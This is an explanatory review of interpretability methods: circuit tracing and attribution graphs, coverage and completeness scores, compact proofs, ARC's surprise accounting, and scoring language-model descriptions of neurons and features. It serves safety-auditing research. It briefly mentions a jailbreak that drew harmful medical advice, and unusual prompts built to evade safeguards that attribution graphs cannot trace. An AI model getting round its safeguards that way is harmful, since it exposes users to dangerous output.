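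Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can combine unrelated mechanisms without losing faithfulness. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A single circuit from an equal mixture of both tasks, with the same number of edges, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the dedicated circuits. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the two dedicated circuits. This happened in most of the mixtures they tried. A researcher who saw only the high scores could mistake two mechanisms for one.

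They suggest sorting prompts before the search by which edges seem to matter on each prompt. This separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, sorted groups did not consistently produce more distinct circuits than random groups.

A task's name is therefore a poor guide to how much of the task a circuit explains. An 87% score on two-name sentences is weak evidence of how well the circuit explains sentences with three names or with letters in place of names, and other circuits might do equally well even on the two-name sentences. Researchers build a separate attribution graph for every prompt, so they don't have to assume that one mechanism serves a whole task.

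## For what share of prompts does circuit tracing yield an explanation?

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining why a model chose a particular token on a particular prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output. The Anthropic team that developed the method in 2025 estimated that they could make sense of the graph for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

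### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer with a few active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

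ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)a(1) + D(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where a(j) lists the scores of the features that read from layer j, nearly all of them zero, and D(j→ℓ) contains the directions that those features add at layer ℓ.

Models often strengthen the same piece of information over many layers, and ordinary transcoders represent this as a long chain of similar features. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the graph from ordinary transcoders had a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may hide steps that the model takes.

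Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

A replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers. For the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably higher. But even a perfect match would leave part of the computation unexplained, because the replacement still relies on the original attention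 layers.

The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. Even small errors at each layer compound.

### Why the local model always matches

A substitute model that chooses a different token half the time is a poor guide to why the original chose its token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's approximation, and add that difference back as an error node, which represents what the features missed. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the rescaling divisors at their values from the original run.

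The local model then matches the original output exactly on that prompt, however good or bad the features are. Suppose one entry of an MLP's output is 10. If the features produce 8, the error node supplies 2. If they produce only 1, the error node supplies 9. An exact match therefore isn't evidence that the features explain anything.

With these values fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product. The score of feature t, before the threshold that sets small scores to zero, is

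score(t) = sum over earlier nodes s of a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of node s, and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection from s to t on this prompt. Their product is the weight of the edge from s to t. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader tracing back from the output can't go past one.

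The local model matches the original exactly only while nothing changes. If researchers suppress a feature in the original model, this may change the attention patterns and the part of a later MLP's output that the features missed, but both stay fixed in the local model.

### From graph to diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. A researcher then labels each remaining feature after reading passages on which it is active, groups features with similar roles and draws a simplified diagram of the groups.

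*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. The model completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. To test the intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, although the direct path shows that the two steps aren't the whole explanation.

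### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from readable nodes instead of error nodes. To compute them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output, I, is the sum over all paths from that node to the output. Every path traced backward ends at either a prompt token or an error node, so

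replacement score = I(tokens) / (I(tokens) + I(errors))

The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs instead. If e(t) is the share of node t's input that comes from error nodes,

completeness score = sum of I(t) × (1 − e(t)) / sum of I(t)

where the sums run over the features and the output, and the output itself has an influence of 1.

For example, suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node, and the feature gets 60% of its input from prompt tokens and 40% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6)/1.9 = 0.76. The completeness score is higher because it counts the link from the feature to the output in full, even though part of the feature's own input is unexplained.

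Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one prompt that the research model completes with "telephone":

| Substitute for the MLPs | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Path length can explain why two graphs with similar completeness have such different replacement scores. If every node gets 78% of its input from readable nodes, then 0.78⁴, or 37%, of the influence along a four-step path passes only through readable nodes. At 80%, the share for a two-step path is 64%. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

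These scores are for unpruned graphs. On an acronym prompt, counting pruned nodes as errors gives a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes kept, 0.70 with the default of 55 and 0.58 with 27.

A high score can overstate how much a graph explains. The scores use absolute values, so two strong influences that cancel each other both count as explained. The scores also leave out how the model computed its attention patterns, so a graph could score 1 while omitting the step a reader most wants to understand.

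Ameisen and colleagues also did not score the final diagrams, which leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that represent "this is a math problem". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions of both scores that count only features belonging to a labeled group, which comes closer to measuring the explanation people read.

### About a quarter of prompts

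Lindsey and colleagues report that circuit tracing gives them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. The figure depends on their own standard for a satisfying explanation and on which prompts they chose, so it isn't an estimate for the prompts Haiku receives in ordinary use.

Several of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. That selection is the important step in the next two examples. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice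 question about the year World War II ended, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

Error nodes caused a different failure when a request for malware used scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text. Prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards are often unusual in this way, so coverage may be lowest on the prompts that a safety auditor most needs to explain.

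A graph also omits inactive features by default, although their inactivity can be the explanation. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently made something up, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive.

When a graph lacks a mechanism, it is hard to tell whether the model didn't use it or the method missed it. Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word.

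### Selection of examples

The published case studies come from the quarter of prompts for which circuit tracing worked. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and call the examples a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. They present the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and add that even the successful diagrams capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A reader who sees only the case studies could easily conclude that the method usually works.

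*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how graphs were selected. The researchers adapted circuit tracing to image generators, inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the later test succeeded. In ten of the experiments, the judges didn't know which image in each pair came from the altered model. Both practices make the tests more credible, but working out how often a graph is readable would require the number of graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis.

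Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether their decomposition of a model's weights was useful for editing by changing one piece so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". They describe the example as cherry-picked, because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted only to emoticons. Even in this favorable case, conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same edit with fewer side effects.

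### Combining the two shares

The quarter measures breadth, while the replacement and completeness scores are closer to fit. If we count a successful graph as explaining 61% of the computation behind its token, and an unsuccessful one as explaining nothing, overall coverage is

0.25 × 0.61 = 0.15

or about 15%. Using the completeness of the pruned acronym graph gives 0.25 × 0.70, or about 18%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines scores from single prompts on the research model with the one-quarter share of prompts from Haiku, whose transcoder was less accurate. Counting the other three-quarters as zero is also too strict, since an unsatisfying graph may still contain some correct steps. If those graphs explained 20% each, the total would be 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 30%. If we again counted them as zero, and the short diagrams that people read represented only a third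 of the influence in the successful cases, the total would be about 8%.

Each graph also covers only one output token, so a 200-token reply has 200 graphs, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

When coverage is low, finding no problems is only weak evidence that a model is safe. If an auditor thinks a dangerous computation is 50% likely and would have a one-in-four chance of understanding it, finding nothing wrong should lower that estimate only to 0.375/0.875, or 43%, assuming no false alarms. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that failing to find problems would be only modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance that the method would miss them.

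### Checking graphs against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measuring the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

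Part of this agreement is automatic. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed during the tests and calculated the edges from the same connections, so the direct effect of one feature on the next was almost bound to match. The tests are therefore informative mainly about whether the effect continues through further steps.

A broader test compared how the local model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, their activations had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated), but the agreement declined over subsequent layers. Agreement was slightly worse for the largest transcoders, so features that reproduce activations better don't necessarily reproduce the mechanism better. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values to change the model's answer, because setting them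 to zero wasn't enough. They suspect that such experiments only partly capture a mechanism, even when the features play the roles that the graph suggests.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, ran a larger check on conversations. They averaged activations over each turn, so a graph has nodes for whole turns instead of single tokens. They then tested the 40 strongest edges per graph in 300 conversations for three kinds of features, a total of 36,000 interventions. The graphs correctly predicted whether the target feature would go up or down nearly 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% in every graph. Predictions of the size of the effect were less accurate and got worse as conversations grew from two turns to six.

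The test covers only the strongest edges, so it doesn't show how many real influences the graphs miss. *Circuit-Diff* compares its chosen nodes with random ones, a useful control for this kind of test.

Der and colleagues also asked Qwen-2.5-7B questions that each related to one of 12 paragraphs of instructions. The relevant paragraph's share of the attribution rose for all eight questions, but only slightly. When they asked for 347 times 28, the math paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%, still below the 8.3% it would have had if all the paragraphs had equal shares. The graph correctly showed a change in the model's computation, but someone who looked only at the largest shares would not have picked out the math paragraph.

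### Automating the reading

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and further tests take longer. Nobody can read graphs for millions of prompts at that rate. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the labeling and most of the grouping, using individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B instead of transcoder features.

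For each neuron, the system calculates how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar contributions, though the researchers choose the number of groups. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's contributions from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual contributions.

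The system recovered an interpretable circuit on questions like the Dallas example about state capitals. The table gives the average scores of descriptions by people and by the system for eight groups of neurons.

| What the description has to predict | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompt tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Which next tokens the group promotes or suppresses | 0.65 | 0.81 |

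The comparison favors the system somewhat, because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores measure how well a description fits its group, not how much of the model's answer the groups account for. Researchers already knew the capitals circuit, which made it a good first test but an easy one. The system also found groups of neurons responsible for a jailbreak that made the model give harmful medical advice, and Arora and colleagues could steer the model with them.

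Automated interpretation can cover many more graphs, but it can't recover information that a graph lacks, so it would not by itself fix the failures caused by error nodes and fixed attention patterns.

### Why a graph is not yet a full explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a full explanation of a model's behavior should be an algorithm that someone can run to get the output. An attribution graph doesn't meet this standard because it records how strongly each node influenced the others on a single run, but not the rule that connects them, and nobody can compute the output from it without the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same criticism of their own graphs.

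For example, suppose a node outputs the larger of two inputs, x and y. If x is 1 and y is 3, the output is 3, and the graph attributes all of it to y. A node that simply copies y would have the same graph. If x rises to 5, the first node outputs 5 and the second still outputs 3, but the original graph doesn't show this difference.

Edge weights can also be misleading on the original prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues note that when an attention head focuses almost entirely on one position, small changes in its inputs have little effect. Methods that measure sensitivity to small changes then tend to underestimate the effect of removing an input entirely.

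The replacement model without error nodes comes closer to meeting their standard because it can process new prompts, although it still uses the original attention layers. It matched the research model's top token on only half the test prompts. The local version matches every time because it takes the missing values from the original model's run.

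## How should an explanation's length count against its coverage?

Coverage scores need a penalty for length, because otherwise anyone can raise a score by copying more of the network into the explanation. A network's own weights would get a perfect score, since they reproduce every output, including mistakes, but a reader would learn nothing from them.

### Description length

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits it takes to write it down, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose a model has answered yes or no to 100 questions. A lookup table of the answers takes 100 bits. A rule that takes 20 bits to write in some agreed language matches 95 of them. To recover all 100, we also have to list the exceptions. It takes about 7 bits to state how many there are and about 26 more to identify them, because there are about 75 million ways to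 choose 5 questions from 100, and 2²⁶ is about 67 million.

| Description of the 100 answers | Bits for the rule | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule that matches 95 answers | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| Rule that matches 70 answers | 20 | 91 | 111 |

The rule that matches 70 answers does better than a coin flip, but on this set it saves fewer bits than it takes to state. If it matched the same share of 1,000 questions, the total would be 906 bits instead of 1,000, because stating the rule takes the same 20 bits however many questions it applies to. A rule with a mediocre fit can therefore still shorten the total if it covers enough questions.

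*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity, which are its description length in bits, the number of entities it contains, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Researchers who judge an SAE by its number of active features are counting entities, which leaves out the size of the dictionary. Description length depends on that size, because identifying one feature among 16 million takes 24 bits, and each doubling of the dictionary adds another bit. The paper reports that scoring SAEs by description length gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

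An explanation's length also depends on what is counted. Circuit researchers use minimality to keep out unnecessary heads. Specifying which 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads belong to the circuit for indirect objects takes only about 95 bits, but running that circuit requires about 5 million of the model's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues, who also aim for short descriptions in their parameter decomposition, ask what kind of description should be short.

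### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations to prove that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, or a higher guaranteed accuracy for a proof of the same length.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models have about 8,300 parameters each and average 99.92% accuracy. The simple explanation of how they work is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies whatever it attends to.

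Anyone can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs, without understanding how the model works. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, including the brute-force check, and measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out.

One shorter proof, called the cubic proof, relies on the fact that attention averages its inputs. To show that a model picks 50 from the sequence 50, 3, 17, 20, it is enough to check simpler sequences that keep 50 as the largest number and 20 as the last, and contain at most one other number, such as 3 or 17. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Even shorter proofs rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

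The proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would most reduce the model's performance, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This is much stricter than replacing the missing parts with an average, because the guarantee has to hold whatever those parts do.

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
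| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without separating averages from deviations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs are about equally long, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. The weaker proof takes the worst case of two quantities separately, even when both depend on the same number, so the two worst cases may require that number to have two different values at once. The stronger proof first separates the average of one quantity, which avoids most of this contradiction.

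A guarantee of 70% is a lower bound on how often the model answers correctly, not the share of its behavior that the explanation covers. The models were almost always right, so nearly all of the missing 30 points come from worst-case assumptions. The guarantee counts only correct answers, so an explanation can yield a high one without predicting any of the model's mistakes.

Gross and colleagues found evidence that the guarantee reflects the quality of the explanation. Some of their proofs treat attention as depending on size alone, which is more accurate for some of the 151 models than for others. With the same proof strategy, models that fit this description better tended to get higher guarantees, with an R-squared of 0.41 for one group of proofs.

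### Noise that compounds

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small leftover parts of the computation with no pattern anyone can describe. If 100 errors of size 1 have unrelated signs, they typically add up to about 10. But a proven bound has to allow for 100 unless the researchers can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. In the four-number models, the simplified description of attention had only a small error. But when the researchers simplified each underlying matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee worthless.

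A later project met the same difficulty in a larger model. Researchers had been writing each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to construct one from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses a single list of features to rebuild the activations at many layers. The bound on the error at layer ℓ is

ε(ℓ) = K(ℓ) × ε(ℓ−1) + t(ℓ)

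where K(ℓ) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and t(ℓ) is the new error at that layer. If every layer can triple a difference and adds a new error of 1, the bound grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40 over four layers, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

The researchers applied this to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but the bound for the whole model guaranteed nothing, partly because several features usually feed the same neuron and the proof has to allow for their combined effect. Adding a penalty during training raised the largest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. In the model's second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the loss recovered by one penalized crosscoder,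 compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Training can therefore make features easier to write proofs about, but not yet enough to give an informative bound for a whole language model.

Hand-written proofs have still been useful for comparing explanations of small networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that published seemingly valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. The crosscoder paper cites later work on networks trained on group operations (a family of algebra tasks), in which a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

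### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation, and revising the conclusion if one turns up. By this kind of reasoning, about a tenth of the digits of π should be zeros, because there is no known reason for any other share. For the four-number transformer, such an estimate came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but it isn't guaranteed to be right, since someone may have overlooked a relation that matters.

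To score these explanations, ARC uses the information-theoretic measure of surprise. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. Then

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the behavior still seems given the explanation. They correspond to a proof's length and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so one can add them.

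ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves of 7 gates each, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR of two random inputs is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which takes 15 bits to state and raises the estimated chance of TRUE to 78%. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, which takes 7 more bits to state. Together, these patterns make the two halves opposites, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR is too.

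| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates makes up most of the explanation, but by itself it improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit. The benefit comes only when the last 7 bits are added. A researcher who drops every step that doesn't immediately improve the total could therefore miss the full explanation.

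The phrase "always TRUE" describes all 256 outputs in far fewer than 23 bits, but it doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. Plain description length would favor the phrase, while surprise accounting requires a reason based on the circuit's structure. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is still good enough if a network has simply memorized a list of facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

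### How far the method has reached

Surprise accounting also suggests a test for when an explanation is complete. Training selects one set of weights from many, and this selection can be measured in bits too. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the model, and applies this test to tiny networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

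The smallest model has 10 parameters, takes two numbers as input and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its explanation takes about 40 bits. Of these, 14 describe the signs and rough sizes of the weights, and 4 specify which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions of the input space. The other 22 come from two regions where the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048, and each of these coincidences adds 11 bits. Training probably had to produce that near-equality to make the model accurate, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling the model fully understood.

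ARC believes it more or less understands a 32-parameter model that reads three numbers, but it has not managed this for a 432-parameter model that reads ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Its researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the larger model's 16 neurons do and used the same idea to build a bigger network by hand, which was right 99% of the time. But they couldn't derive the trained model's accuracy from its weights. They had found a good way to do the task without fully explaining how the trained model does it, much as the circuits for identifying indirect objects do that task better than GPT-2 small.

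ARC now concentrates on an easier test, which Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe in *Competing with sampling*. To pass, an estimate calculated from the weights must be more accurate than one made by sampling (running the model on random inputs) with the same amount of computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, passed this test on networks with four hidden layers and about 328,000 weights. They tracked averages, correlations and similar statistics of the activations from layer to layer without running any inputs, and in some cases outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew for rarer outcomes, which matters for safety. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure that never appears in any sample.

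Those networks had random weights, so there was no trained behavior to explain. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares them to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that current methods break down as networks get deeper and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better ones. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. According to *Returning to ARC*, it is easy to measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a simple type of math problem, but nobody can calculate that rate by analyzing how the model works.

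### Short explanations that nobody can read

An explanation with a low total surprise might consist of numerical relations that mean nothing to a person, just as a compressed file takes fewer bits than the original text but can't be read. Counting operations has a similar problem, since multiplying two large matrices takes one line to write but millions of steps to carry out.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answers that people don't have to read the explanation, because an algorithm will use it to estimate whatever they want to know. ARC therefore describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". This is a good answer when the question is how often a model will fail in some specified way, but it is less helpful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what kind of failure to look for.

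Another reply is that shortness and understanding tend to go together. For each proof, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers one would still have to measure in the model after accepting the proof's assumptions. The count was about a billion for brute force, 16,000 for the cubic proof, and between 4,000 and 8,000 for the shorter ones. One short proof also showed that the last number in the sequence has little influence except through attention. But people already understood these models before writing the proofs, and Gross and colleagues say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. The results therefore don't show that a short explanation found by an optimizer would be readable.

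Ayonrinde and Jaburi define description length relative to background knowledge, which better reflects what a reader needs. The same explanation then has different lengths for different readers. For someone who knows basic logic, "one half is the opposite of the other" is a short explanation of the TRUE circuit, but someone else would also need the rules for AND and OR. They acknowledge that interpretability researchers have no settled measure of simplicity. Until there is one, it is most informative to report coverage at several lengths, as Gross and colleagues did with their proofs, and to test separately whether people understand the result.

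## How much of an activation can a description in words capture?

Language models can describe parts of a network in words and turn those descriptions back into numbers that researchers can score. Researchers first used them on single neurons, and more recently on whole activations.

### Describing single neurons

A neuron is one unit in an MLP layer and has a single value at each token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of the pattern, such as "days of the week". It then used only that description to predict the neuron's value at every token of ten passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

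Most scores were low. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average of 0.15, with lower scores in later layers. The score is a correlation, and squaring it gives the R-squared from regressing the actual values on the predictions, so a score of 0.15 means that the description accounts for about 2% of a neuron's variance. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which corresponds to at least 64% of the variance, but considered most of them not very interesting.

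Even a score of 0.15 doesn't show that the description helped. Five of the ten passages are those on which the neuron was most active, and the other five are random. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 400 of these neurons, for which GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.16. OpenAI's files list the five most active passages first, and a rule that used only this order, without any description, scored 0.23. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, which inflates its score somewhat.

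### Missed and false cases

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the best of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly selected 300 neurons from about 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. They had a language model list words and phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron activated on those words and phrases. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

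On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit their descriptions (the precision), and only 50% of the words that activated them fit the descriptions (the recall). For example, the neuron described by "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions contained some information. But among these 300 neurons, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not have higher F1 scores.

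The original score misses many cases where a description wrongly predicts activation, because those cases are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description covers is wrong. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the mistake has no effect on the score about 95% of the time.

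Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If certain neurons carry the year, copying their values from that prompt into one about 2023 should change the answer to "2001". On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the model contained suitable neurons that the descriptions failed to identify.

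### Describing features

Researchers now mostly describe SAE features instead of neurons. A large model could have hundreds of millions of these features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), so the compute needed to write and score descriptions matters. Two popular scores are based on a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. In detection, the model reads a description and a passage and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

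Chen found that a rule could do well at fuzzing without reading any descriptions. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, the language models had a balanced accuracy of 84%, where guessing gives 50%. A rule that only counted the marks reached 97%, because the software put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on passages where it was active. This rule had to be given the number of marks on the inactive passages, but a version without that information still got 90% on 500 new features, compared with 84% for the language models.

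The result casts more doubt on the scores than on the descriptions. Chen built a test from ordinary passages without such cues. On this test, predictions from the real descriptions of 49 features had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual values, compared with 0.01 when the descriptions were shuffled among features. The descriptions therefore carry information, though a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only 11% of the variance. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or methods are wrong.

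Many descriptions are also too broad. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every case in which the feature is active but also many in which it isn't, and correlation scores penalize this too little. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared descriptions with exact text-matching rules. About half the descriptions were nearly perfect, with an F1 of at least 99.5%, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

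### How a natural language autoencoder works

A feature's description summarizes one pattern across many passages, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation at one layer and one token of a particular text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method. It uses two models that both start as copies of the model under study.

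The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt to describe the activation, which is inserted in place of the numbers for one of the prompt's tokens. It writes several short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens in total.

The reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the original activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. The researchers rescale all activations to length 1, so the NLA recovers only an activation's direction.

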